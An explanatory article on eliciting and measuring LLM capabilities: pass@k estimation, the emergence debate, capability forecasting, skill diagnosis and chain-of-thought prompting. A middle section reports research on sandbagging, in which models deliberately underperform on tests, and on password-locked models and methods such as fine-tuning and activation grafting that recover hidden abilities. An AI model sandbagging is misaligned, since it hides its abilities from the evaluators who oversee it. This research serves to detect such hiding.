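# Eliciting reasoning and planning from large language models, and directing them once elicited

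## Abilities that training produces without anyone specifying them

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing with the single objective of raising the probability it assigns to whatever piece came next in the original. Trained models can translate, write programs, do arithmetic and work through problems of several steps, although nobody wrote a procedure for any of these tasks. A model may still solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next, or succeed only when the request is worded a particular way. *Elicitation* means getting such an ability to appear by rewording the prompt, drawing many answers and picking among them, surrounding the model with other software, or training it further. Directing the ability toward the user's goal is a separate task that can fail in its own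 ways.

### From next-token prediction to text

The pieces, called *tokens*, are whole words, fragments of words, digits and punctuation marks. Given the text so far, the network computes a number called a *logit* for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. In training, the penalty at each position (the cross-entropy loss) is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 0.11 for a probability of 0.9. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the network's parameters, which are billions of numbers, to reduce the average penalty.

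The optimisation keeps parameter changes that lower that penalty. For the text after "17 × 24 =", these include changes that let the model compute the product, even though nothing in the penalty refers to arithmetic or planning.

To generate text, a program picks one token from the distribution, appends it, runs the network on the longer text, and repeats. Under *greedy choice* it always takes the most probable token. Under *sampling* it draws at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called *temperature*, T, controls how far the draw strays from the favourite. The program divides every logit z by T before the softmax:

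p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Suppose three candidate tokens have logits of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature (T) of 1, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. The most likely token's probability rises to 87% at T = 0.5 and drops to 51% at T = 2. As T approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always chooses the most likely token.

Greedy decoding gives the same answer to the same request every time, apart from small numerical differences. Sampling gives different answers, and because each token becomes part of the input for the next, one unlikely digit near the start can change everything after it. Under sampling, a model's ability to do a task is therefore a matter of how often it succeeds.

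### Base models, post-trained models and two meanings of "latent"

A *base model* is a network that has been trained only to predict the next token. It continues whatever text it is given, so it may well follow an exam question with another question, as an exam paper would, instead of an answer. *Post-training* is everything developers do to the parameters afterwards, by showing the model example answers or by rewarding some of its own. It turns a base model into the kind of assistant most people have used. A *reasoning model* has been post-trained to write a long *chain of thought*, the intermediate steps, before its answer. OpenAI released an early one, o1-preview, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek trained R1 largely by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check decides which attempts earn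 a reward.

The word "latent" has two uses in this field that are easily confused. A *latent ability* is one that a model has but does not reliably show. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) uses the word in this sense when it notes that post-training often brings out latent capabilities, so that models with similar amounts of training compute perform very differently. "Latent reasoning" usually means multi-step computation inside the network's hidden states, the arrays of numbers that one layer passes to the next, without writing out the steps. *Unwritten reasoning* is a clearer name for this. A model may add two small numbers perfectly reliably by unwritten reasoning, in which case the ability is not latent in the first sense.

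### Two valid schedules in sixteen attempts

In an invented example, a small haulage firm asks a post-trained model for a delivery schedule covering two vans and twelve stops, with a time window at each stop and a load limit for each van. A short program, called a *verifier*, accepts a schedule only if it meets every constraint. The firm sends the same request 16 times at a temperature above zero, and the verifier accepts 2 of the 16 schedules. The model can evidently produce a valid schedule, but it fails too often for the firm to give its drivers one unchecked.

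Two measures describe the situation. *Pass@1* is the share of problems that a model solves in a single attempt, and *pass@k* is the share that it solves in at least one of k attempts. For a single problem both are probabilities, which a benchmark averages over all its problems. Given n recorded attempts of which c were correct, the standard estimate for any k up to n is

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

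where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The denominator counts every set of k attempts that one could pick out of the n, and the numerator counts the sets that contain nothing but failures. For the haulage firm, pass@1 is 1 − 14/16, or 12.5%. For k = 8 there are 12,870 possible sets, of which 3,003 contain only failures, so pass@8 is 76.7%.

The combinatorial formula is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the sixteen-attempt experiment equals the true pass@8. A simpler calculation treats the measured 12.5% as the model's true success rate, so eight attempts all fail with probability 0.875⁸ and pass@8 is 65.6%, eleven points below the combinatorial result. This is equivalent to drawing eight attempts from the recorded sixteen with replacement. The same failure can then be drawn twice, and eight draws cover on average only about six and a half different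 attempts. Eight real requests are eight separate attempts, so the combinatorial formula draws without replacement. In statistical terms, the curve 1 − (1 − p)^k bends downwards, so putting a noisy estimate of p into it gives an answer that is too low on average.

An unbiased estimate can still be wrong in a particular case, though. If the model's true rate happened to be exactly 12.5%, the true pass@8 would be 65.6%, and the better formula's estimate would be too high. Sixteen attempts are too few to tell, since two successes are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate between about 2% and 38%.

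A high pass@8 is also useful only to someone who can tell which of the eight schedules is valid. A firm with no verifier would care more about all-of-k success, the share of problems that a model solves in all k attempts. As k grows, pass@k becomes less a measure of what a user will get in everyday use and more a measure of the model's *accessible support*, the complete solutions it can produce within a feasible number of attempts.

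### The claim of emergence and the reply

Nobody trained the model on this firm's vans. Researchers have disputed since 2022 how a general objective produces such an ability and whether anyone could have predicted it.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) proposed the definition that most later work starts from. It calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extending the trend of the smaller models would not have predicted it. The paper collects dozens of cases. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOPs (floating-point operations) and 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models made the same jump only at 10²³ FLOPs and 68 billion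 parameters. The paper also counts some techniques as emergent, such as prompting for a chain of thought, which did no better than prompting for the answer alone until models reached roughly 10²³ training FLOPs.

One of their cases cautions against blaming a model's design for a failure that scale may fix. On Word in Context, a benchmark about the meaning of a word in different sentences, GPT-3 did no better than chance one-shot, even at 175 billion parameters. Its developers reasonably suspected the architecture or the training objective. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the major changes they had proposed.

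Calling an ability emergent implies both that nobody specified it and that it appears abruptly as models grow. On the first claim, Wei and colleagues observe that the tasks in question are not explicitly part of pre-training. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo soon challenged the second. Their 2023 paper, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, traced much of the abruptness to how the models were scored.

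Their argument needs only a line of algebra. Let p be the probability that a model gets any one token right, and let the answer be L tokens long. If the scorer gives credit only when every token is right, and if errors are independent, the success rate is p^L. For a ten-token answer:

| Per-token accuracy | Exact-match success (p¹⁰) | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.6% | 4 |
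| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |

Between 0.80 and 0.95, the model improves steadily by the measure in the right-hand column, while exact-match success rises from 11% to 60%. The first row explains the flat part of the famous curves. A model that succeeds 0.6% of the time will, more often than not, score zero on a 100-question test, and an observer will conclude that the ability is absent.

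Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four sizes of GPT-3 model with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they rescored the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens, the apparent jump in performance between model sizes became a smooth improvement. When they kept the all-or-nothing score and added more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of the claimed cases of emergence occurred under two metrics, exact string match and a multiple-choice grade that gives credit only if the correct option has the highest probability. They could also make abilities appear to emerge in image networks that nobody had thought emergent, by choosing a score with a threshold.

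This explains away much of the apparent emergence, but the paper refutes less than its title suggests. Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly do not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities. They also concede that the independence assumption is false. It is far from true in a delivery schedule, where one late arrival delays every stop after it. Errors therefore cluster, so p¹⁰ illustrates the mechanism but is useless as a forecast.

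A schedule with eleven of its twelve stops right still fails the twelfth customer, so the firm's verifier requires an exact match. For someone who needs the whole answer, the usable ability does arrive quickly, even though a smooth underlying improvement explains the speed. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that cross-entropy improves in small models while their accuracy stays at chance, but this did not let them predict the scale at which accuracy would rise sharply. They also pointed out that many of their cases were classification tasks, where errors have no long string to compound over.

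The reply is weakest on multiple-choice tests. Schaeffer and colleagues replaced the multiple-choice grade with the Brier score, a squared distance between the model's probabilities and the truth, and the jumps they examined disappeared. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects that a model can improve on such a score without learning anything about the questions. Suppose each question has four options and the correct answers are evenly distributed among them. A model that always puts all its probability on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5. One that puts 25% on every option scores 0.75, which is much better, though neither model can tell right options from wrong ones. A metric for multiple-choice questions should measure whether a model can do that, and the paper argues that emergence remains under such a metric.

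Schaeffer made some progress on this in later work. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) followed individual questions through the steps that turn raw probabilities into a benchmark score. On the science test ARC Challenge, training compute correlated strongly (above 0.75) with the log-probability of the correct answer for about 90% of questions. When the probabilities were rescaled to count only the listed options, that share fell to about 40%. Accuracy also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options, which change much less regularly as models grow. Switching to the Brier score did not restore predictability.

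Random variation between training runs also contributes to sudden jumps in ability as models grow. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) examined many models that differed only in their random seed, on the task of adding numbers longer than those in training. At many sizes, the models fell into two clusters, one good and one poor. Anyone who trains a single model per size will see a jump where the results switch from the poor cluster to the good one, and a different seed would have moved that jump or smoothed it away.

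### Forecasting an ability before it appears

Forecasting a large model's abilities from small ones should be possible if the underlying quantities are smooth, but the record in 2025 was poor. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling, and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them (39%). On the rest, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, showed no trend, was too noisy to read, or improved suddenly. CommonsenseQA, a question-answering test, scaled erratically in one group's experiments and smoothly in another's, so predictability is not a fixed property of a task. The paper draws its data from two existing projects and leaves open the possibility that better methods will make scaling more predictable. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reaches a similar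 conclusion about metrics, finding that well-chosen ones reduce the irregularity but do not remove it. More encouragingly, it also finds that a model's loss corresponds closely to its capability, even across changes of architecture, as long as the pre-training data stay the same.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) improves on earlier methods by training a network, instead of fitting a formula, to extrapolate from a model's accuracy so far and its token-level losses. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for logistic curves. The method presumably has little to extrapolate from before an ability emerges, when accuracy is still at its floor.

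van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, attack that situation directly. Small models that all score near zero provide no trend, so the researchers make the test easier by degrees until they score something. One way is to put the first part of a worked solution in the prompt. Another is to show the whole solution with a share of its words masked, and a third is to add a stronger model's logits to those of the model under test at every token. Accuracy rises smoothly with the amount of help, even for very weak models, and help turns out to trade off against scale in a regular way. The researchers fit one surface to both variables and read it off at zero help.

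The forecasts for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, used only models trained with up to 10²⁰ FLOPs to predict the accuracy of a model trained with a thousand times as much compute. That model's actual accuracy was 25.9%. The hinted forecast came within 3 points, while an ordinary scaling law was 13 points too low. Across all the model families and benchmarks in the main comparison, the median error fell from 21 points with the ordinary method to 4.3 with the hinted one. In one case, the ordinary method used the two smallest models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family to predict that a larger model would score nearly 100% on a competition mathematics test, but the larger model scored 12%.

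These are the best numbers so far, but they have limits. The method needs a reliable worked solution for every problem, and nobody has those for a really new ability. Only one of the five model families was a purpose-built series with a single training recipe, and on that series the average error rose from 3.3 points to 10.2 when the researchers used only one random seed per size. The main results also leave out the pairs of family and benchmark on which every model scored zero unaided, so they give little indication of how often the method would predict an ability that never appears. Work of this kind has also only recently reached the hardest reasoning tasks. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports that earlier scaling laws of this kind had not been tested on graduate-level science and olympiad programming.

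It is not even clear which measure of ability to forecast. van Adrichem and colleagues ranked seven models with accuracies between 1.7% and 3.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, by average accuracy and by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. At k = 5 the two rankings agreed fairly well (0.62 on a scale where 1 is the same order and 0 is chance), but at k = 50 the agreement was only 0.05. The model with the highest average accuracy may therefore not be the one most likely to answer correctly at least once in many attempts.

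Another approach is to examine the network's internals during training. In the single-author preprint *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 tiny transformers that differed only in seed and watched for an ability to continue repeated sequences. The circuit behind that ability has a known forerunner, a component that attends to the previous token, which appeared a median of 975 training steps before the ability, or about 15% of the run. When Howe built an artificial language in which the forerunner was useful on its own, it gave a false alarm in all ten runs where the ability could not form. A rule that also required early signs of the behaviour gave no false alarms and a median of 1,900 steps' notice. Watching for the first rise of the ability's own circuit also gave no false alarms, but the median notice was only 550 steps. These methods depend on knowing the circuit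 in advance, and nobody knows the circuit for a task like scheduling vans.

### No switch to call the ability

People argue about whether abilities emerge abruptly as models get larger, but however that argument about metrics ends, nobody specified those abilities. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) uses a thought experiment to separate the two issues. If developers had only ever used models large enough to acquire every ability with ease, nobody would know how small models perform. There would be no jump to explain, but the abilities would still be unplanned.

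*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out that engineers built each of a pocket calculator's arithmetic functions with an efficient mechanism behind it. The user runs a function by pressing its key. No engineer built a scheduling function into the haulage firm's model. Training may well have formed internal parts that contribute to scheduling, but nobody labelled them or connected them to a command, so the firm can't run them directly. The firm's request enters the network as more text to continue, and it raises or lowers the odds of a valid schedule through the same next-token probabilities that govern everything else the model writes.

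## Testing whether the model has the ability

The model produced two valid schedules in sixteen attempts. The haulage firm could reword its request, generate more schedules and keep one the verifier accepts, train the model on good schedules, or buy routing software instead. The right choice depends on why the other fourteen attempts failed. The model may do each part of the job fairly well but make a mistake somewhere, or it may be unable to combine the parts, or very bad at one of them.

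*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes exhibiting an ability from possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it responds well across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the ability if some reasonable prompt would get it to exhibit it, and a prompt is reasonable only if it doesn't supply the ability. When the task is translating single French words, the prompt may ask the model to imitate a professional translator but may not include a French–English dictionary. By the same standard, the firm may describe its vans more clearly, but a prompt that includes a finished schedule tests only whether the model can copy.

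### Complete solutions and component skills

The softmax gives every token some probability, so in principle a model can write any text, including every valid schedule. Accessible support therefore needs a limit on attempts. Li and Liu (2026) introduced the term in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* and picture it as a landscape. Behaviours in a "basin" turn up under ordinary sampling, those in a "tail" are rare on the first attempt but appear over many, and those behind a "barrier" require a series of improbable intermediate steps. The boundaries depend on the sampling settings and compute budget as well as the model, so a firm that can run 16 attempts will draw them in different places from one that can run 16,000.

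Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, adds a second measurement, *primitive coverage*: how far the model can carry out each component skill when someone else has already decided which step comes next. If a solution has m steps, and q(j) is the probability that the model executes step j correctly in isolation, then

primitive coverage = min[q(1), q(2), …, q(m)]

Qu takes the minimum because one unreliable component can spoil the whole solution. High and low values of the two measurements give four combinations.

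| Complete solutions within reach | Component skills | State | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Reliable | Amplification | Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers |
| No | Reliable | Composition-limited | Examples that combine the skills, easier problems first, partial solutions, or rewards for intermediate steps |
| No | Unreliable | Acquisition-limited | Teaching the weak skills before or alongside reinforcement learning |
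| Yes | Unreliable | Diagnostic mismatch | Checking the test |

Reinforcement learning suits the first state because it needs successful attempts to reward. Training makes these attempts more frequent, so pass@1 should rise a lot, while pass@k at large k should rise only a little. When the model has the skills but almost never produces a complete solution, most training attempts earn no reward, and the model has little to learn from. If training succeeds anyway, both measures should rise, because the model now produces solutions that it almost never produced before.

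The last row of the table is suspicious because a complete solution has to consist of some valid sequence of steps, and a model that can't do the steps shouldn't be able to produce the solution. Most likely, the tester has the wrong list of steps or a bad way of testing them.

Both measurements are continuous, and the four states have no sharp boundaries between them. Qu counts both a solution that appears once in five attempts and one that appears once in 100,000 as amplification, although the second would take far more sampling to find and reward.

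### Taking the measurements

In Qu's protocol, the tester must finish measuring and classifying before seeing the results of any further training. The tester starts with worked solutions from an independent source, such as human annotators, a stronger model or a program, then checks them and breaks each into an ordered list of steps. If a problem has several valid breakdowns, all of them count.

The tester then samples many independent attempts at each problem under fixed sampling settings and records the success rate per attempt and pass@k. Pass@k at the largest k the available compute allows is the estimate of accessible support. A larger k also makes a lucky correct answer more likely. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that picks at random has a 94% chance of choosing correctly at least once in ten attempts. Someone therefore has to read a random sample of the successful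 attempts and report how many reached the right answer by invalid steps.

Each component of the task has its own probe, which gives the model the result that the earlier steps would have produced and names the operation to perform. The tester reports both the average and the minimum score, because one noisy probe or an arbitrary choice about how finely to divide the task can lower the minimum.

Another measurement, the *handoff curve*, helps locate the source of a model's failures. The tester gives the model the first t steps of a verified solution and records how often it completes the rest correctly, H(t). The *composition gap*, H(t) − H(0), is the improvement over working unaided. Qu treats a large gap as consistent with difficulty in assembling a solution, but some gap is inevitable because the model has fewer steps left to get wrong. Suppose a model completes a twelve-step task 12.5%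 of the time and every step carries the same independent risk. Each step then succeeds 84% of the time, and giving the model the first six raises its success rate to 35% even if it has no special trouble with assembly, so only a rate well above 35% would suggest such trouble.

To assign a state, the tester needs to choose a cut-off for each measurement in advance, then vary it to see whether the classification changes. Qu has no principled way of choosing the cut-offs.

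When the model succeeds at the task but fails the probes for the steps it was expected to use, the tester reads the successful attempts. If the model took a different route, the probes should test the steps it used instead. If it followed the expected steps, the probes need fixing. The attempts may also be invalid, for example because the model had memorised the answer and wrote a justification around it. Success of that kind will probably not carry over to new problems.

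### Models that mastered the parts and failed at the whole

Qu tested the scheme on an artificial task with two operations on five-digit strings. Operation F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit and drops any carry. Starting from 48213, F gives 82134, and G then gives 12134. Each problem requires two to four operations, including at least one F and one G, and a program checks every intermediate string as well as the answer.

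Three small models, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, learned either F alone or both operations separately. Some versions were then also trained on 100 or 300 examples that mixed the two. Every version then had the same 150 updates of reinforcement learning, which rewarded only completely correct attempts. The table gives pass@1 on 150 unseen mixed problems before and after reinforcement learning, and the after figure is an average over three runs.

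| Earlier training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F only, plus 100 mixed examples | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F only, plus 300 mixed examples | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, plus 100 mixed examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
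| F and G, plus 300 mixed examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

The models trained on F and G separately performed each operation almost perfectly, but before reinforcement learning, none solved a single mixed problem in 64 attempts at each. Two of the three learned nothing from reinforcement learning. After training on only 100 mixed examples, Qwen3-1.7B succeeded in 6.4% of attempts, and reinforcement learning then raised that to 45.2%.

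Gemma probably had some accessible support before its jump from zero to 47.6%, and the test was too small to detect it, so the jump is probably not a counterexample. Qu found in the training logs that Gemma had already solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts at each. If it solved each of those six only once, it succeeded about once in 21,000 attempts. At that rate, all 9,600 attempts on the unseen problems would fail about 64% of the time.

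The last row of the table is an example of amplification. Qwen3-1.7B's pass@64 was already 89.3%, so it could rise by at most 10.7 points, while pass@1 rose by 23.7. With 100 mixed examples instead of 300, the same model's pass@64 rose from 18.0% to 48.2%, so reinforcement learning also enabled it to solve many problems that it had previously failed in all 64 attempts.

The experiments support the first measurement much better than the second. After 300 mixed examples, the models that had never practised G on its own solved a few mixed problems, which required applying G, but they still scored between 0% and 1% on the isolated G probe. Their primitive coverage was therefore close to zero. A tester relying on that number alone would have advised against reinforcement learning, yet it raised their pass@1 to between 17% and 40%. Perhaps the probe missed this ability because the models had seen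 G only inside longer problems. Qu concedes that the results do not establish that primitive coverage predicts anything that accessible support does not.

Some indirect evidence suggests that component skills matter. A hundred mixed examples gave some success to models that knew both operations, but none to models that knew only F. All of this evidence comes from very small models and a task with two known components. People can divide a solution in mathematics or programming into components in many ways, and nobody has yet shown that the diagnosis works in those fields.

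### A diagnosis for the delivery schedules

Suppose the haulage firm tests the model on four components and gets these invented scores. The model correctly totals a van's load 99% of the time, works out the next arrival time 97% of the time, and judges whether an arrival falls inside its time window 98% of the time. It adds one more stop to a half-finished route without breaking a constraint 88% of the time. Primitive coverage is therefore 88%, the lowest of the four scores. Since 2 of 16 complete schedules were valid, the case looks like amplification, and the firm can reasonably sample more or train on the attempts the verifier accepts.

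The minimum hides how often a schedule calls on each skill. Twelve stops need twelve additions to a route, twelve arrival times and twelve window checks, plus one load total for each van. If errors were independent, the chance of getting everything right would be

0.88¹² × 0.97¹² × 0.98¹² × 0.99² ≈ 11.5%

This is close to the 12.5% the firm observed. The match proves little, because errors in a real schedule cluster. But ordinary slips would be enough to explain the failures, so the firm has no reason yet to suspect a separate difficulty in combining the skills. Raising the route-building score from 88% to 95% would increase the product to about 29%.

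If the model had the same component scores but produced no valid schedule in a thousand attempts, its problem would be combining the skills, and the firm should show it schedules worked through from start to finish. If the model got only 20% of arrival times right, more sampling would mostly waste money. The firm would have to teach the model to calculate them or use an ordinary program instead.

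The firm should also run some random schedules through the verifier. If the time windows are so loose that one random schedule in ten passes, two successes in sixteen are hardly evidence of ability. One day's deliveries are weak evidence for a diagnosis, so the firm should repeat the test on other days, including some with tight windows.

### When the test finds nothing

Even if all sixteen schedules had failed, the model's true success rate could be as high as 17%, at 95% confidence. After n failures in a row, the upper limit is roughly 3/n for large n, so it is about 0.3% after a thousand failures. The limit never reaches zero, and it applies only to that prompt and those sampling settings. Under Greenblatt and colleagues' definition, one good prompt is enough to show that a model has an ability, but showing that it doesn't would require ruling out every reasonable prompt.

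The test may also demand unrelated skills. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) borrow this concern from developmental psychology, where a child may fail a test because its instructions are too hard. They compared more and less demanding tests of the same abilities, including analogical reasoning and judging whether a sentence is grammatical. Models scored lower on the more demanding versions, and the difference was largest for models with fewer parameters and less training data. The haulage firm's model may similarly fail because it gets a complicated output format wrong.

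Models may also deliberately perform below their ability in a test, which makes a low score weaker evidence still.

Nobody knows the full abilities of an ordinary model, so to compare elicitation methods, researchers need a model with a hidden ability they can verify. They train a model to show an ability only when the prompt contains a password. They then measure how close each method can bring the model, without the password, to its score with the password.

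Greenblatt and colleagues ran the first large comparison of training methods on such models. For tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, supervised fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, required a few hundred demonstrations. Training on one part of a hidden domain usually restored the rest, but training on subjects outside it worked poorly. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, performance stayed below the target no matter how many the researchers used.

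They also tried methods that need only a way to tell good answers from bad, without demonstrations. These recovered most of the hidden ability in programming but did much worse in mathematics, where the locked model produced so few correct answers to reward. The researchers caution that a password lock is simpler than whatever hides an ability naturally, and that their models had been trained on the hidden skill, which may have made it easier to recover.

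Later studies differ on which methods are reliable. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic tried to find out which of five models had hidden abilities. Changing the prompts didn't help much, because models without hidden abilities often improved just as much. Training on one correct demonstration of the test restored the full performance of both models with hidden abilities. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) had been more favourable to prompting. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), it found that both prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden abilities, though only fine-tuning worked for programming, and that adding a steering vector to the model's internal activations failed.

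Le and colleagues show that a different intervention on the activations, *grafting*, can work. It measures how far the activations extend in a chosen direction when the ability is visible, and sets them to that value when it is hidden. Accuracy hardly changed until the value crossed a threshold, which would explain why a small push in the right direction had failed. *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) instead adjusts a small number of *attention heads*, the components that move information between positions in the text. The columns below use different scales. The first gives the share of the hidden performance that a method recovered, and the second gives accuracy.

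| Method | Le and colleagues: share recovered, eleven models | Niyigaba and colleagues: accuracy, two Mistral models |
|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples in the prompt | – | 58% and 51% |
| Writing the start of the answer for the model | – | 57% and 50% |
| Fine-tuning | 90–103% | 28% and 18% |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added parameters (LoRA) | – | 39% and 21% |
| Random noise in the parameters | 0–3% | 16% and 16% |
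| Grafting | 94–101% | – |
| Adjusting selected attention heads | – | 52% and 52% |

Fine-tuning works almost perfectly in one column and poorly in the other. The two groups used different models, and the choice of demonstrations is probably another reason. Niyigaba and colleagues took theirs from MMLU, but the hidden ability in the Mistral models, built by Hofstätter and colleagues, concerned hazardous knowledge. Taylor and colleagues saw a similar failure when one of their models had a hidden ability on a single test and demonstrations from other tests did nothing to restore it. To find out whether a model can schedule vans, one should therefore train it on schedules.

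Grafting needs a few pairs of examples, two to five in the best cases, of the model's activations with the ability visible and with it hidden. Someone looking for an unknown ability won't have these. When Le and colleagues did without the password, recovery on one set of tests fell to about 28%. They also tried a model with an extra defence on top of the password lock. Grafting made it slightly worse and fine-tuning recovered no more than 19% of the gap, so anyone without the password might have concluded that the ability was gone. Yet the password still brought accuracy to within four points of the original.

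### Did the training find the ability or supply it?

Training on demonstrations can also make a model seem to have more hidden ability than it does. Taylor and colleagues found that a model with no hidden ability gained ten points on graduate-level science questions after a single demonstration. On another test, training raised a model's score by about 35 points, although giving it the password raised the score by only 13. They had picked the best checkpoint from each training run by its score on the test itself, which inflates the gains. At noughts and crosses, most models reached nearly 100% because the opponent always played the same moves, so a model could win by repeating the game in the demonstration.

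Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose to separate eliciting from teaching by measuring how much a model has to absorb from the training data. A latent ability and an absent one can produce the same score before training, but a latent one should need far less information to appear. Their measure is

excess description length = Σ [ℓ(i) − L]

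where ℓ(i) is the model's loss on training example i just before it learns from that example, L is the finished model's average loss on new examples, and the sum runs over all the training examples. With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits. Suppose the loss starts at 2.3 bits and ends at 0.3. If it drops all the way after the first example, the total is 2 bits. If it falls steadily over 1,000 examples, the total is about 1,000 bits, and the training has probably taught the model something new.

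*Bits That Count* (2026) reports that when a model already has an ability, a few bits from one example were often enough to unlock a large share of its maximum performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) restricts how much of the model can change. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%.

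A quick improvement can still have a trivial cause. Donoway and colleagues point out that models often learn the answer format first, which lowers the loss early on without adding any new ability. If the haulage firm's model improved after one example schedule, the firm would need to check whether the model's schedules now met more of the constraints or were only formatted so that the verifier could read them.

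## Prompting the model to reason in writing

Rewording the request costs the haulage firm almost nothing, so the firm should try that before training the model or buying routing software. The best-known way to do this is to ask the model to write out its reasoning before it answers.

### Why written steps help

Nearly all large language models are *transformers*, networks with a fixed stack of layers. To produce one token, a transformer sends the text so far through the stack once, from bottom to top. Each layer works on every position at the same time, using only what the layers below it have computed. The lower layers can't use a result computed near the top unless the model writes it down. The written token then joins the input, so every layer can use it on the next pass.

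Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, calculated a limit on the work a model can do between one written token and the next. They count only operations that have to wait for one another. Adding 1,024 numbers takes ten of these, because a network can add all the pairs at once, then all the pairs of sums, and so on. By this count, the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 performs at most

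11,322 + 20 × log₂ T

operations in series per token, where T is the length of the text in tokens. At the model's maximum of about 131,000 tokens this comes to 11,662, and doubling the length of a text adds only 20. Most of these operations are routine arithmetic inside the layers, so the number of useful reasoning steps per token must be far smaller.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer of fixed depth can perform any computation that a circuit of T simple logic gates can, by writing T intermediate tokens. In the proof, the model imitates one gate per token. It looks up the gate's two inputs, computes the output and writes it down for use in later steps. Without written steps, a transformer of fixed depth and fixed numerical precision can't even tell whether a long enough string of zeros and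 ones contains an odd number of ones.

A handful of written steps adds little. If the number of written tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input's length (about ten for an input of 1,000 tokens), a shallow circuit could try every possible sequence of them in parallel, so they add no real serial computation. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) also found little benefit from a logarithmic number of steps, and more from a number proportional to the input's length.

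Li and colleagues also trained transformers from scratch on several tasks, including one that resembles following five cups through a long series of shuffles. Shallow models that had to answer immediately were right about 20% of the time, no better than guessing among five positions. Models that wrote down the arrangement after each shuffle did well. The written steps might have helped only by giving the models more to learn from, so the researchers gave other models the same intermediate results as training targets without letting them write the results down, and those models did much worse. The theorem shows that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them, and some of the claims about which problems are serial rest on unproven conjectures.

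Planning seems to be one of the serial problems. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that, if widely believed conjectures are true, shallow circuits can't solve the general problem of choosing a sequence of actions when the outcomes are partly random. They expect a network of limited depth to struggle to plan much in a single pass.

A delivery schedule involves both parallel and sequential work. A model can total a van's load in parallel, but the natural way to find the arrival time at the fifth stop is to start from when the van left the fourth. The output format therefore matters. If the model writes an arrival time beside each stop, it has the number it needs to work out the next one. If it lists all the stops first, it has to commit to a route before writing any times.

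### Worked examples and a single sentence

Around 2022, ordinary language models did badly on simple math word problems. Wei and colleagues added a few solved problems to the prompt, showing the intermediate steps as well as the answers. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 16% to 47%, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Kojima and colleagues then replaced the examples with one sentence, "Let's think step by step", which also improved results on many problems.

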